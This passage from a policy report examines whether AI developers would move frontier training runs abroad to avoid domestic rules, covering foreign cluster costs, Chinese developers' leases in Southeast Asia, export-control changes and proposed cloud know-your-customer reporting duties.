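Small sites would be more useful to a developer that only just crossed a legal threshold. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 57 days on the Norwegian cluster. But a run of 5 × 10^27 FLOP, ten times the one in the table, would take about eight months at the Malaysian site and a little over three months at Colossus 2. The gap between foreign and American sites may widen, because the five largest data centers that Epoch AI expects by 2028 are all American. The biggest, a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, would draw 2,263 megawatts.

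Other countries are planning large data centers. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* lists announced projects of a gigawatt or more in the Emirates, Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil, totaling almost 24 gigawatts. BTW Media's *Firmus, Nvidia plan 360MW AI hub in Batam* reports that three companies have agreed to build a campus in Indonesia with 170,000 Nvidia chips. But announcements are weak evidence of future supply, and the chips for many of these sites need American export licenses.

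### Reserved chips and long contracts

Most existing clusters already have customers. SemiAnalysis found in early 2026 that short-term rentals of every type of AI chip had sold out, and that customers had booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. Half the providers it asked could not supply even 64 H100s or H200s. Later prices do not suggest a surplus. Sarı's median price for the newest chips was $5.45 an hour in November 2026, up from $2.12 two years earlier.

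A developer also can't easily rent 100,000 chips for just the 145 days it needs. Most large "neoclouds," companies that specialize in renting out AI chips, want customers for at least a year and prefer two or three. A one-year lease of 100,000 H100s at $2.35 an hour would cost about $2.1 billion, and the run would use only 40 percent of that time. The developer could use the remaining time for other work, such as answering users' queries, if it has any. But a company that went abroad only to avoid a rule would have to commit to much more chip time than its training run needs.

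Leading AI companies usually lease computing capacity for four or five years. SemiAnalysis describes typical deals of 50 or 100 megawatts, equal to about 24,000 or 48,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. By Epoch AI's conversion, the larger deal is equivalent to about 120,000 H100s and could complete the 5 × 10^26 run in four months. Deals large enough for the run are therefore routine, but they take planning and commitment. A four-year lease of 100,000 H100s at the 2026 contract price would cost $8.2 billion. Some customers now pay more than 20 percent in advance, which would be over $1.6 billion for this lease.

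The developer probably has similar commitments at home. If it has reserved a cluster in Ohio and trains in Johor, it pays for both. It can use the Ohio chips for other work, and during a shortage it might sublet them, as SemiAnalysis reports some customers do. But chips in a cluster designed for training may earn less when the company uses them for something else.

### Waiting for a new site

A developer that cannot find a free cluster could commission one. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated how long a major AI data center takes from project approval to first operation:

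| Country | Months to first operation |
|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 22 |
| United States | 24 |
| United Kingdom | 34 |
| South Korea | 40 |
| Germany | 42 |

These are rough medians, and they leave out the search for a site, early permits and about a year of growth to full capacity. Individual projects vary widely. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, had its first phase running in 13 months, while the American company Colt took six years after buying land in Mumbai to open a smaller data center there. Land clearing at DayOne Nusajaya in Johor began in June 2023. Epoch AI estimates that the first two buildings were running by the end of 2024 and that the site reached its present size in October 2026, 40 months after clearing began.

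Epoch AI's estimates for a Meta site in Aiken, South Carolina, work out to about $84,000 per Nvidia B300 chip, including the building and power equipment. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 would cost roughly $8.4 billion. No company would spend that much to avoid one rule on one model. A foreign data center makes sense only as a long-term investment, and the rule may have changed by the time it opens.

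Delays also cost money. In the Carnegie model, a three-month delay costs the owner of a 100-megawatt American site $178 million. An AI developer may lose more, since it also falls behind its competitors. SemiAnalysis estimated that Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to over $25 billion in early 2026, or about $2 billion a month. If releasing a new model a month late cost such a company only a tenth of a month's revenue, it would lose about $200 million, more than a quarter of the rent for the whole run.

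War could lengthen the wait in the Gulf, and the 22-month figure for the Emirates predates the conflict with Iran. Phillips-Robins and colleagues also modeled a prolonged war that delayed construction by a year, raised building costs and added a yearly insurance premium of 1 percent of the capital cost. In that scenario, the Emirates fell from first to sixth of the ten countries, and a site there was worth 7.8 percent less than an American one.

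### Dividing a run among several sites

If no single foreign cluster is large enough, a developer might combine several. In conventional training, the chips share their results after every step, which requires very fast connections. In newer methods, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites average their changes, so they communicate much less often. Researchers introduced an influential version called DiLoCo in 2023, and have since found ways to exchange updates while training continues and to continue training when some machines fail.

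The method works at moderate scale. Rahman reports that the machines training Covenant-72B, a 2026 model, spent 94.5 percent of their time computing and only about a twentieth communicating. The project compressed the updates by a factor of 146 with negligible loss of quality. But a model can also learn less from each operation when its copies diverge, and the 94.5 percent figure does not measure that loss.

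Rahman built a simulator from published experiments to estimate the full slowdown on larger runs. It assumes very small sites on household-grade internet connections, which are harsher conditions than a developer leasing data centers would face. A simulated run on two sites kept about 80 percent of the efficiency of a single cluster, while one on 625 sites kept only about 15 percent. With many sites, most of the loss comes from averaging copies of the model that have learned from different data. These results are extrapolations, and a frontier run could do better or worse.

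Fast fiber between large data centers should reduce the loss. Rahman also describes a 2025 analysis in which Jaime Sevilla and Anton Troynikov judged it technically feasible to join 23 large data centers with 4,800 kilometers of cable. Their aim was to get around limits on local power supply, which is the more common reason companies are interested in such training.

A few medium-sized foreign sites could replace one large one. The Norwegian and Australian clusters together have about 97,000 H100-equivalents. They would finish the 5 × 10^26 FLOP run in 149 days with no efficiency loss, or 186 days at 80 percent efficiency, which is slow but usable. Using hundreds of small sites would waste most of the computing the developer paid for.

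Combining sites doesn't solve the shortage, though. Both clusters would have to be free at the same time, and the developer would need two contracts and depend on two host governments. Each site would also need its own copy of the model, so the model could be stolen from either one.

### Theft and interference by the host

The model's weights are worth hundreds of millions of dollars and fit on a few hard drives. Brookings lists foreign intelligence services and insiders among the threats to overseas sites, and sabotage and covert manipulation of AI systems among the possible harms. U.S. sites face the same threats, but abroad the developer may know less about the operator's staff, and the host country's own intelligence service may be a threat.

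If the host shut down the cluster or took the chips, the developer would lose time and any rent paid in advance, but little of the training itself. The developer could send a checkpoint home every day, with each transfer taking 19 minutes, so a sudden seizure would destroy at most about a day of computing. On 100,000 H100s at $2 per chip-hour, that is worth $4.8 million. The developer would then need another cluster to resume training, and finding one might take months in a tight market.

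A backup does not protect against theft, which may give a rival the model's abilities without paying for them. If the developer would lose $700 million when a competitor obtained the weights, each additional percentage point in the probability of theft would add $7 million to the expected cost of going abroad, slightly more than the electricity price difference above. A ten-point increase would add $70 million, as much as two weeks' rent. Nobody can estimate these probabilities well, and they surely differ between Norway and the Gulf. This calculation also leaves out harm to outsiders, so a company that considered only its own losses would accept more risk from a foreign site than the public would want.

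A host government's influence over a developer grows the longer the developer stays. Brookings warns that because relocation is costly, host governments may gain leverage over American decisions if much of the industry comes to depend on foreign sites. A developer doing a single four-month run has little to fear, but one that has paid $1.6 billion in advance on a four-year lease has good reason to avoid offending the host government.

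Data centers in some regions also risk physical attack. On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centers in the Middle East, cutting off power and setting off fire suppression systems, which caused water damage. Iran's military has since threatened the Stargate site in Abu Dhabi. According to one estimate cited by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, the price of war insurance in the Gulf rose nineteenfold, to $5 million for $100 million of coverage. Operators can reinforce buildings and install defenses against drones, but Brookings doubts that these measures would reliably withstand a sustained attack.

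### When the move would pay

Moving a run makes financial sense if the cost of complying with the rule, multiplied by the chance that the move avoids it, is greater than the extra rent, the cost of delay and the expected loss from theft or interference. The duties now in force in the United States almost certainly cost too little to justify a move. If compliance with SB 53 took 30 specialists at $500,000 a year each, the annual total of $15 million would equal about three days' rent on 100,000 H100s. A developer would lose more than that if the foreign cluster opened a week late, and it would still have to file most of the documents after moving.

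A rule that stopped training would be much more expensive. If a 90-day order left the same cluster idle, the rent alone would be about $430 million, and the delay to the model might cost more. Avoiding such an order could justify a foreign lease. But an order under the FRONTIER Act would still apply after a move, so training abroad would benefit only a company already prepared to break the law, and the bill's maximum daily penalty is about twice the daily rent.

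A developer would have the strongest reason to move a training run abroad if a costly rule applied only to training in its home country. Even then, a developer without a foreign cluster could probably comply faster than it could move the run, unless the rule delayed training by many months or banned it.

Moving a training run abroad is cheaper and easier for a company that already has foreign capacity for other reasons. If construction stays on schedule, OpenAI should be using about two million H100-equivalents in Abu Dhabi by early 2028. It would already have paid for the chips and accepted the security risks, and it could transfer a checkpoint there in minutes. A domestic rule that delayed its next run by even a few weeks might then be enough to make it move that run abroad.

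## Chinese developers' use of data centers in Southeast Asia

Chinese companies' use of rented chips in Southeast Asia is the best documented case of developers moving training abroad because of a legal restriction. That restriction limited U.S. chip exports and did not regulate the safety of training.

The Financial Times reported on the practice in November 2025, in an article that The Irish Times also ran as *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025). Two people with direct knowledge said that Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, and ByteDance, which makes Doubao, were training their latest language models in data centers across Southeast Asia. They said this offshore training had increased steadily since April 2025, when the Trump administration moved to restrict sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. Alibaba and ByteDance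 did not respond to requests for comment. The article is good evidence that the practice existed, but it says little about the scale because it gives no chip counts or dates for any particular run.

Nvidia's H20 had only about 15 percent of the arithmetic power of its H200, but its large memory bandwidth made it good at inference, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*. Losing the H20 therefore did not deprive Chinese companies of a strong training chip. It may have led them to move more training abroad indirectly, because they needed their better chips at home to serve users, though this is a guess.

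DeepSeek, another leading Chinese developer, faced the same American rules as Alibaba. But people familiar with its work told the Financial Times that it trained in China, where it had built up a large cluster of Nvidia chips before the export bans.

### How the leases work

Chinese developers that train models in Southeast Asia usually do so in data centers they do not own. The economist Garcia Herrero (2026) found in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* that 84 percent of the region's data center capacity is colocation, in which a landlord provides space, power and cooling to tenants. The landlords include American private equity firms, regional conglomerates and companies with Chinese links.

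A cloud company then installs the chips and rents them out. China Money Network's *China’s Struggle to Reduce Dependency on Nvidia Amid AI Chip Shortage* (2026) reports that Tencent agreed to lease 100,000 chips in Southeast Asia from the American company Oracle, and that ByteDance and Alibaba were pursuing similar deals. Some of these data centers have B300s. If all of Tencent's chips were B300s, they could complete the 5 × 10^26 FLOP run described earlier in about 58 days.

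The Financial Times' sources said that Chinese developers typically leased data centers that non-Chinese companies owned and operated. But Garcia Herrero found that two of the region's largest data center landlords, Bridge and DayOne, have ties to China, mainly through ByteDance. Both accounts could be right if a China-linked landlord houses chips that belong to someone else.

The chips stay in the data center throughout the lease. The developer sends its code and training data over a network, directs the run from China, and receives the finished weights the same way. Wallstreetcn's *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, a report on the risks of using Southeast Asian computing power, explains why this was mostly legal as of August 2026. U.S. export rules centered on the movement of physical goods, so a data center that had bought its chips lawfully did not export them by running a Chinese customer's job. A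 company could still break the law if it was on a U.S. blacklist, hid its ownership behind a shell company, or smuggled the chips into China.

The same report says that many Chinese companies had settled on training models abroad and running inference in China, for which less powerful chips are adequate. Trained weights can be sent back to China quickly. The 2.8 trillion weights of Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing developer Moonshot, would take about seven and a half minutes to transfer over the 100-gigabit-per-second link described earlier. Alibaba and ByteDance also keep some finished models in Southeast Asia to serve customers outside China.

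Chinese data law requires some training to stay in China. Industry insiders told the Financial Times that the companies are not allowed to move private data out of the country, so they must do any training on a Chinese client's own records there. For example, Alibaba would have to fine-tune Qwen in China to adapt it to a Shanghai bank's customer files. Pre-training takes more of the computing, and it could move abroad, presumably because it relies much more on public text.

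The delay in sending signals between China and a foreign data center probably doesn't prevent rented chips there from being useful for large training runs. The fast connections that training needs are all inside the cluster, and an engineer's commands can arrive a fraction of a second late without slowing the chips down. ChinaTalk doubts that rented foreign chips are much use for such runs because of this delay. A reader objected on similar grounds under the article and suggested that limits on exporting user data were the bigger barrier.

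In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology policy director, accused Moonshot on social media of training on a cluster of Nvidia GB300 chips in Thailand. The accusation was part of a wider complaint that Moonshot had copied abilities from Anthropic's best model. If he was right about Thailand, a frontier-scale developer trained remotely on some of the newest chips available.

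Chinese developers could also legally have used data centers in the United States. BIS controls exports, and Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that chip sales to companies operating in the United States are not exports, even if the buyer has a foreign parent. *No Red Flags*, a SemiAnalysis article by Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), states more bluntly that a Chinese company may build a data center in the United States and use it from abroad. Yet the best-known clusters are in places like Johor. A company that expects trouble with American authorities has a reason to prefer a data center they cannot enter, and a U.S. developer in that position would have the same reason.

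### How much they rent

Nobody outside the industry knows how much computing power Chinese companies rent. Cloud providers do not publish the figure, and *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* says they are not known to share it with the U.S. government. Researchers have to estimate it from reported deals.

ChinaTalk tried to count every chip that Chinese companies could use, by source, in H100-equivalents. For rented chips, it assigned a range of possible sizes to each known cluster and added an allowance for undiscovered ones. It ran a simulation that drew values from these ranges 200,000 times. The largest single source of uncertainty was a cluster in Johor that Oracle runs for ByteDance.

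| Source of computing power | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Legally imported | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Total | 2,800,000 | 1,800,000 to 4,800,000 |

By these figures, rented chips are the largest source, at more than a third of the total. A second ChinaTalk article instead estimated the total from the needs of China's models and reached nearly the same number.

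In October 2026, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, published a lower estimate, cited by Garcia Herrero, that rented foreign computing power makes up 23 percent of China's total in 2026 and could reach 32 percent in 2027. According to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian account of the study, Chinese companies rent about 1 million of 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026, rising to 2.8 million of 8.8 million by the end of 2027. The total covers Chinese-made chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and foreign cloud services, the same four sources that ChinaTalk counted. The two studies agree closely on the amount rented, but the think tank's percentage is lower because its total is much larger, partly due to its later date.

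According to Garcia Herrero, two-thirds of China's overseas rental demand is in Southeast Asia, which would be about 670,000 H100-equivalents. That may be too low, because Epoch AI estimates that the DayOne site in Johor alone has 584,000, and 100,000 B300s for Tencent would be equivalent to another 250,000. The figures could still be consistent if many of DayOne's tenants aren't Chinese, or if Oracle has yet to install much of what Tencent ordered.

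Garcia Herrero also made her own estimate of the share of all working data center capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia that has Chinese links. Her estimate is 32 percent counting only known owners and tenants, and would be 63 percent if every unknown tenant were Chinese. In Malaysia and Thailand, the share exceeds 45 percent. These figures include ordinary data centers as well as AI clusters, and a building can count because of who owns it, so they show how much the region's landlords depend on China but are weak evidence about AI training.

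None of the estimates separates training from inference. But even a tenth of the rented chips, about 100,000 H100-equivalents, could finish the 5 × 10^26 FLOP run in under five months.

### When the rule changed

The leases depended on a gap in American law, and companies reacted within days when the United States closed much of it. On November 19, 2026, BIS issued a rule requiring a license to rent large amounts of restricted computing power to Chinese companies. That week, Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal for Nvidia Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. At the posted median price of $5.45 per chip-hour, the money would have rented about 3,100 chips for a year. If the chips were as fast as B300s and were used only for training, at 40 percent utilization, they would have performed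 about 10^26 operations, roughly the amount at which California's SB 53 begins to apply.

Suppliers also pulled back. The Emirati company DAMAC, which had reportedly been supplying Alibaba with Nvidia computing power, canceled a $49 million land purchase in Malaysia the day after the rule took effect, according to a Korean news report, *"中 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존"...통제 시 큰 타격 예상* (정, 2026). SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies delayed or canceled after the rule, according to *SemiAnalysis* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026).

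According to the Korean report, Moonshot expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses access to foreign computing power. That forecast assumes a complete cutoff, which may not happen. The report also describes Zhipu, another Chinese developer, as having difficulty with a model it had planned to release in November. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*, Moonshot has looked for alternatives in Europe, mainly for inference, though it also asked about training clusters. The new rule applies to data centers there too.

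SemiAnalysis suggests that Chinese developers may now train models at home and run inference abroad, the reverse of their earlier practice. That would make sense under a rule that exempts small rentals, since a company can spread users' queries over many small clusters much more easily than it can spread a training run.

Moonshot and DAMAC complied quickly, but others may not. Nanos and colleagues say their data show that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China itself, and the Institute for Progress attributes about 22 percent of China's AI computing power to smuggled chips. A cloud operator has more to lose than a smuggler because it needs bank loans and further shipments from Nvidia, and it can't hide a data center. A change in the law may therefore affect leasing more quickly than other workarounds.

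### No known case of flight from a safety rule

No public evidence shows that any developer has moved a training run abroad to avoid a safety rule. The accounts of Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Moonshot all give a shortage of good chips as the motive. China Money Network puts the domestic supply of AI chips in 2026 at 3.5 million, against demand of more than 5 million. Garcia Herrero reports that two leading Chinese chips perform 55 to 75 percent below Nvidia's H100, which is four years old.

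The lack of a known case is only modest evidence that safety rules don't drive companies away. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year and asks mainly for documents, so developers have had little reason to leave. A company that did leave would also try to keep the move quiet. Chinese companies said nothing about their leases, which became public because operators talked to reporters and officials investigated. But that happened in a market that grew over several years. In Johor, data center capacity under contract rose from under 400 megawatts at the end of 2023 to more than 2.3 gigawatts. One American company renting one cluster for four months would be much harder to notice.

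Moonshot also has a much larger incentive than a San Francisco developer does. It fears losing at least six months on every major model, while SB 53 might cost the San Francisco developer the equivalent of a few days' rent.

Restricting Chinese developers could make it easier for American developers to move training runs to Southeast Asia. Chinese developers rent about 1 million H100-equivalents. If nearly all of these are outside the United States and China, they make up around a third of the computing power there. Nanos and colleagues report that data center operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and Garcia Herrero is watching whether large American cloud companies take over the space. Operators have until February 17, 2027, to get licenses for their Chinese customers or cut them off. An operator in Johor that loses ByteDance as a customer could then lawfully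 rent the same chips to a developer from San Francisco.

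## Cloud know-your-customer duties: whom they reach and whom they miss

A cloud operator knows who is paying for a training run, how many chips the customer is renting and for how long, which a regulator would otherwise have to learn from the developer. The U.S. government has proposed a know-your-customer (KYC) duty for cloud companies, similar to the one that requires banks to identify their customers to make it harder for criminals to move money. The proposal covers only foreign customers of American clouds, so it would not cover a San Francisco developer that rents a cluster from an Emirati company in Abu Dhabi.

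### The 2024 proposal

The Bureau of Industry and Security's proposed rule *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, published on January 29, 2024, concerns "infrastructure as a service." The industry uses this term for renting out processing power, storage or networks on which customers run software they choose. The definition includes the bare-metal machines that large AI developers usually lease.

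An American provider would first have to find out whether each customer is a U.S. person, which includes citizens, permanent residents, companies organized under U.S. law and anyone located in the country. It would have to do the same for the customer's beneficial owners, the individuals who own at least 25 percent of the customer or exercise substantial control over it. If all of them are U.S. persons, the rest of the rule wouldn't apply to the account. Otherwise the provider would have to verify their identities and record their names, addresses, sources of payment and the IP addresses they use to reach the service. It would have to keep these records for at least two years after the account closes or goes out of use.

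The rule would pass the same duties to foreign resellers, which rent capacity from an American provider and rent it out again. The provider would have to ensure that each reseller runs its own identity checks. If the provider knew that a reseller had failed to correct a problem, it would have 30 days to end the relationship.

The part closest to a training-stage rule is a reporting duty for large training runs. A provider would have to file a report within 15 days of learning of a transaction "by, for, or on behalf of a foreign person" that could result in a large model with potential uses in malicious cyber activity. The report would include the customer's identity, the estimated number of operations, the start and end dates, the chip type and the customer's measures for protecting the weights. BIS left the technical threshold for a later notice but suggested it might depend on the computing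 power used in pre-training. The duty would also apply to a provider that was aware of a high probability of such a transaction or willfully avoided the facts, because the definition of "knowledge" covers both.

These deadlines are short enough for BIS to learn of a large training run well before it ends. In one of the rule's own examples, a transaction is reportable once a foreign company signs an agreement to train a qualifying model on an American provider's machines. BIS would therefore hear about a 145-day run on 100,000 H100s before it started or in its first weeks. If the customer came through a foreign reseller, the report could take 30 days.

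But BIS could do little in response except ask for more information. The rule would let the Secretary of Commerce restrict accounts for certain foreign persons or countries, but only after finding that they used American clouds for malicious cyber activity. Providers would then have at least 180 days before they had to act, and the run would be over by then.

The maximum civil penalty is $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. A provider that failed to report a training run using computing power it rented out for $690 million could owe almost $1.4 billion. Willful violators could face up to 20 years in prison.

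i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, argued that the rule's definition of a covered service was vague enough to include almost any online service that lets users enter information. The complaint has some basis, since BIS said the definition includes services for delivering web content and looking up domain names. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), from a technology policy think tank, questioned the cost, given how little the government had published about the threat. BIS's own estimate of total compliance costs, from about $271,000 to $171.7 million, was too wide to settle the question. The upper figure assumes that more than 1,800 telecommunications resellers might all be covered by the rule.

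These objections are much weaker against the training reports. Most of the burden comes from checking many small customers for hackers, whereas very few customers can afford a frontier training run. BIS estimated that a report on one would take about 20 minutes to prepare.

### Legal basis and status

The proposal rests on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and two executive orders issued under it. The first, Executive Order 13984, which President Trump signed on January 19, 2021, directed the Commerce Department to require identity checks on foreign cloud customers. The second, President Biden's 2023 order on AI, added the training reports and the checks by foreign resellers.

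Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order but kept his own from 2021. The White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2026), a notice signed on March 24, extended the underlying emergency for a year. It lists the 2021 order among the steps taken under the emergency and marks the 2023 order as revoked. BIS therefore still has instructions to write a rule on identity checks, but the training reports and the reseller duties were based on the revoked order. The president could restore both with a new order because the statute has not changed.

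BIS had apparently neither finalized nor withdrawn the rule by December 2026. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, lists it as proposed and not enacted, but the entry is based on a copy from March 2025. No American cloud company currently has to report a foreign customer's training run under the rule.

### Four combinations of customer and cloud

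The table shows how the rule would apply if BIS adopted it as written in 2024.

| Customer and cloud | Example | Identity check | Training report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign customer, U.S. cloud | An Emirati developer rents a cluster in Ohio from an American company | Yes | Yes |
| U.S. customer, U.S. cloud | A San Francisco developer rents the same cluster | Only to establish that the customer and its owners are U.S. persons | No |
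| U.S. customer, foreign cloud | The San Francisco developer rents from an Emirati company in Abu Dhabi | No | No |
| Foreign customer, foreign cloud | A Chinese developer rents from a Malaysian company in Johor | No, unless the Malaysian company is reselling an American provider's capacity | No, with the same exception |

In the first case, U.S. law reaches the American provider, and the customer is the kind the government wants to know about. The third case is the offshoring case, and it falls outside the rule for two reasons. First, the provider is an Emirati company, not a U.S. person, and Mondaq's legal commentary *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposed Rule Impacting AI* confirms that the rule on its face does not apply to non-U.S. providers. Second, the customer is an American company, which the rule exempts even on an American cloud.

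To catch the offshoring case, a rule would have to close both gaps by covering American customers as well as foreign clouds. If the Emirati company rented its machines from Amazon and resold them, it would have to run identity checks as a foreign reseller, but it would have nothing to report because its customer is a San Francisco company with American owners.

BIS had a reason to leave American customers out of the cloud rule, since the quarterly reports it proposed later in 2024 would have covered American developers. The cloud rule would have covered foreign developers, which BIS could not easily compel to report, by requiring their American cloud providers to report on them. Together, the two rules would have produced a report in the first three cases, though in the third there would have been no operator's report to check the developer's against. Neither rule is in force, so the government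 has no such reports.

### Branches, subsidiaries and affiliates

American companies run many data centers abroad, where the rule's effect depends on which legal entity signs the contract. The definition of a U.S. person includes an American company's foreign branches, which are offices of the same legal entity. If a Chinese developer leased chips in Johor from the Malaysian branch of an American cloud company, the branch would have to check the developer's identity and report a large training run, even though the chips are in Malaysia.

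BIS stated that a foreign subsidiary of an American provider would not count as an American provider, after several commenters argued that including subsidiaries would go beyond the 2021 order. An American parent could avoid the know-your-customer duty by having a Malaysian subsidiary buy the chips and sign the lease. If the parent kept the chips and the subsidiary rented them out, the subsidiary would probably count as a foreign reseller, and the duty would apply. The duty might or might not cover Oracle's lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent in Southeast Asia, depending on how Oracle arranged it.

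Owning a data center building does not by itself create a duty to report. In another of the rule's examples, an American company trains a model for a foreign client on machines it keeps in someone else's facility, and the American company has to report the run. By the same logic, American private equity firms that own data centers in Malaysia and lease out the space would not have to report, as long as they don't also provide the computing.

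The rule would treat a U.S. developer's foreign affiliate as a foreign person. If a San Francisco developer set up a company in Abu Dhabi and that company rented a cluster from an American provider, the provider would have to report the training run. It would have nothing to report if the parent rented the same machines for itself. Having the parent sign for the affiliate would not avoid the report, because the rule also covers transactions on behalf of a foreign person. If the affiliate rented from an Emirati company instead, neither party would be a U.S. person and the rule would not apply. A developer could therefore avoid a report by renting from an American provider for its own use, or from a foreign provider through either company.

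BIS has also used a customer's headquarters as a test. In January 2025, it warned cloud providers about customers that were headquartered, or had a parent headquartered, outside a list of favored countries. BIS said that helping such a customer train a controlled model created "a substantial risk" that someone would export the weights without a license. The warning, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, was part of a broader export rule that the Trump administration abandoned that May. Checking the parent's headquarters keeps a foreign company from avoiding the test through a shell company, but BIS still treated the foreign customer as the danger.

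### Proposals to do more with cloud providers

Researchers have suggested using cloud companies to oversee AI development in general. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed checking only customers that use enough computing power to train a frontier model. Providers would verify these customers' identities, keep records and report those that fit a "high-risk" profile set by the government. The government could order providers to deny those high-risk customers access, and it would revise the computing-power threshold as training became more efficient.

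A provider has most of the information needed to apply such a threshold, since it bills by the chip-hour and can convert the hours into operations with the run-time formula described earlier. At 40 percent utilization, 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million H100-hours, which a customer with 100,000 chips would use in 29 days. The provider may not know the utilization exactly, and the same total takes 93 million hours at 30 percent and 56 million at 50 percent, so a regulator would need to set the limit with some margin.

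*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Egan and six co-authors, 2024) proposes four roles for cloud providers. As securers, they would protect weights and data from theft. As record keepers, they would log how much computing each large customer used. As verifiers, they would check a customer's identity and some of its claims, such as whether a run had passed a legal threshold. As enforcers, they would refuse or cut off customers that broke the rules. The paper compares these roles with those of airlines, which keep passenger records, check identities and deny boarding.

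It also recommends extending the record-keeping and checks to American customers that train frontier models, which would cover the second case in the table. Outsiders find it hard to verify whether a developer has crossed the thresholds in California's SB 53, and this change could help. For example, a cloud company in Ohio could confirm that a developer had passed 10^26 operations even if the developer didn't disclose it.

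For now, providers could show that a developer had a duty, but not that the developer had carried it out. According to the paper, they can probably use technical data they already hold to tell training from inference and measure how much computing was used. Without access to the customer's code and data, they cannot currently tell what data a model learned from or whether the developer ran a particular safety test. "Confidential computing," which uses protected hardware to prove facts about a job without revealing its contents, might eventually make these checks possible, but it needs more research.

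The same limit partly addresses the privacy objection, because a provider that reports only identity and chip-hours does not have to read anyone's files. Egan and Heim argue that no trade-off with privacy is necessary because providers already collect the usage data. That seems too optimistic, since providers would also have to send the data to a government, and the size and date of a developer's next training run are valuable trade secrets. Foreign governments may also hesitate to buy from American clouds that report to Washington, a risk that *Governing Through the Cloud* acknowledges. A high threshold limits the problem to a few companies, but those companies have the most valuable secrets.

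Customers might also divide a run among several accounts. This would rarely work within one cluster, because the accounts would have to exchange data constantly over the operator's network. It would work better across different operators. A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP spread evenly over six operators would use about 8.3 × 10^25 on each, so with a reporting threshold of 10^26, none of them would have to report the customer. The developer would need six available clusters and would lose some efficiency. Egan and Heim want providers to cooperate with one another and with the government to detect such evasion, and ask for guidance on how much information providers may share under antitrust law. Lowering the reporting threshold to 10^25 FLOP would also help, because the developer would need more than 50 operators to stay below it, but providers would have to report many more customers.

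Some developers own their data centers, so they have no outside provider to check them. *Governing Through the Cloud* says they should not avoid KYC duties by classifying the work as internal, and Egan and Heim suggest that such companies could monitor and record their own use. An in-house record is weaker evidence, because the company that keeps it is the one under scrutiny. KYC is most useful when the operator and the developer are independent of each other, as they would be if the San Francisco developer rented from an unrelated company in Abu Dhabi.

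The most serious objection to the duty as a check on offshoring is that customers will move to clouds without it. Companies warned BIS in 2021 that foreign customers would switch to providers headquartered elsewhere. *Governing Through the Cloud* states that the scheme's success "hinges on its multilateral adoption" for this reason. The risk is real with small customers, who have many providers to choose from. A frontier developer has far fewer, because large clusters outside the United States are scarce and American companies run many of them. The duty would reach those clusters if Congress extended it to foreign subsidiaries and to American customers. It would still miss clusters that Emirati or Malaysian companies own and run, where only the host country could impose customer checks directly.

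Moving training abroad also removes an advantage that Egan and Heim see in regulating cloud access. A provider can cut off access to a rented chip at any moment, whereas the government cannot take back a chip once it has left the country. In Abu Dhabi, an Emirati company would control access, and U.S. law would not require it to cut off a customer.

### Attaching the check to the chips

The United States can still influence such a company when the company wants American chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used this approach for sales to China in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on January 15. Under the rule, BIS reviews applications to export Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case, where it previously presumed that it would refuse them. The chips must have a total processing performance, the export-control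 measure of chip power, below 21,000. The exporter must also meet a list of conditions, several of which concern the people who will use the chips remotely.

The exporter must obtain a description of the recipient's know-your-customer procedures and submit it to BIS. Those procedures must prevent remote access by military users, weapons programs and companies on U.S. blacklists. The exporter must also list every intended remote user that is located or headquartered in China, Russia, Iran or five other places, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. If the recipient plans to rent out the chips, the exporter must verify that the recipient will not give the barred users remote access to any algorithm trained on those chips. The recipient also may not transfer weights trained on the chips to a user not disclosed in the license unless BIS agrees.

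A data center company in Shanghai is not a U.S. person, so the 2024 proposal would not bind it unless it resold American capacity. But under the January rule, it must screen its customers if it wants H200s. The condition on weights goes further than ordinary KYC because it restricts where the trained model may go.

How well this works in practice is uncertain. The preamble describes the procedures as "rigorous", but the exporter only has to submit a description of them, and BIS may find it hard to learn whether a company in China follows them. BIS reserves the right to check the certifications by any method it considers appropriate. Its main sanctions are punishing an exporter that made a false statement and refusing further chip exports, but refusal matters only while the recipient wants to buy more.

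BIS could attach a similar condition to chips for the Abu Dhabi cluster. The license might require the operator to identify and report every customer, of any nationality, that uses more than 69 million H100-hours in a year, or the equivalent on newer chips. This would cover the third case in the table, where the operator is Emirati and the customer American, because the duty would come from the chip license and would not depend on either company's nationality. The report would come from an independent company with a reason to keep BIS satisfied.

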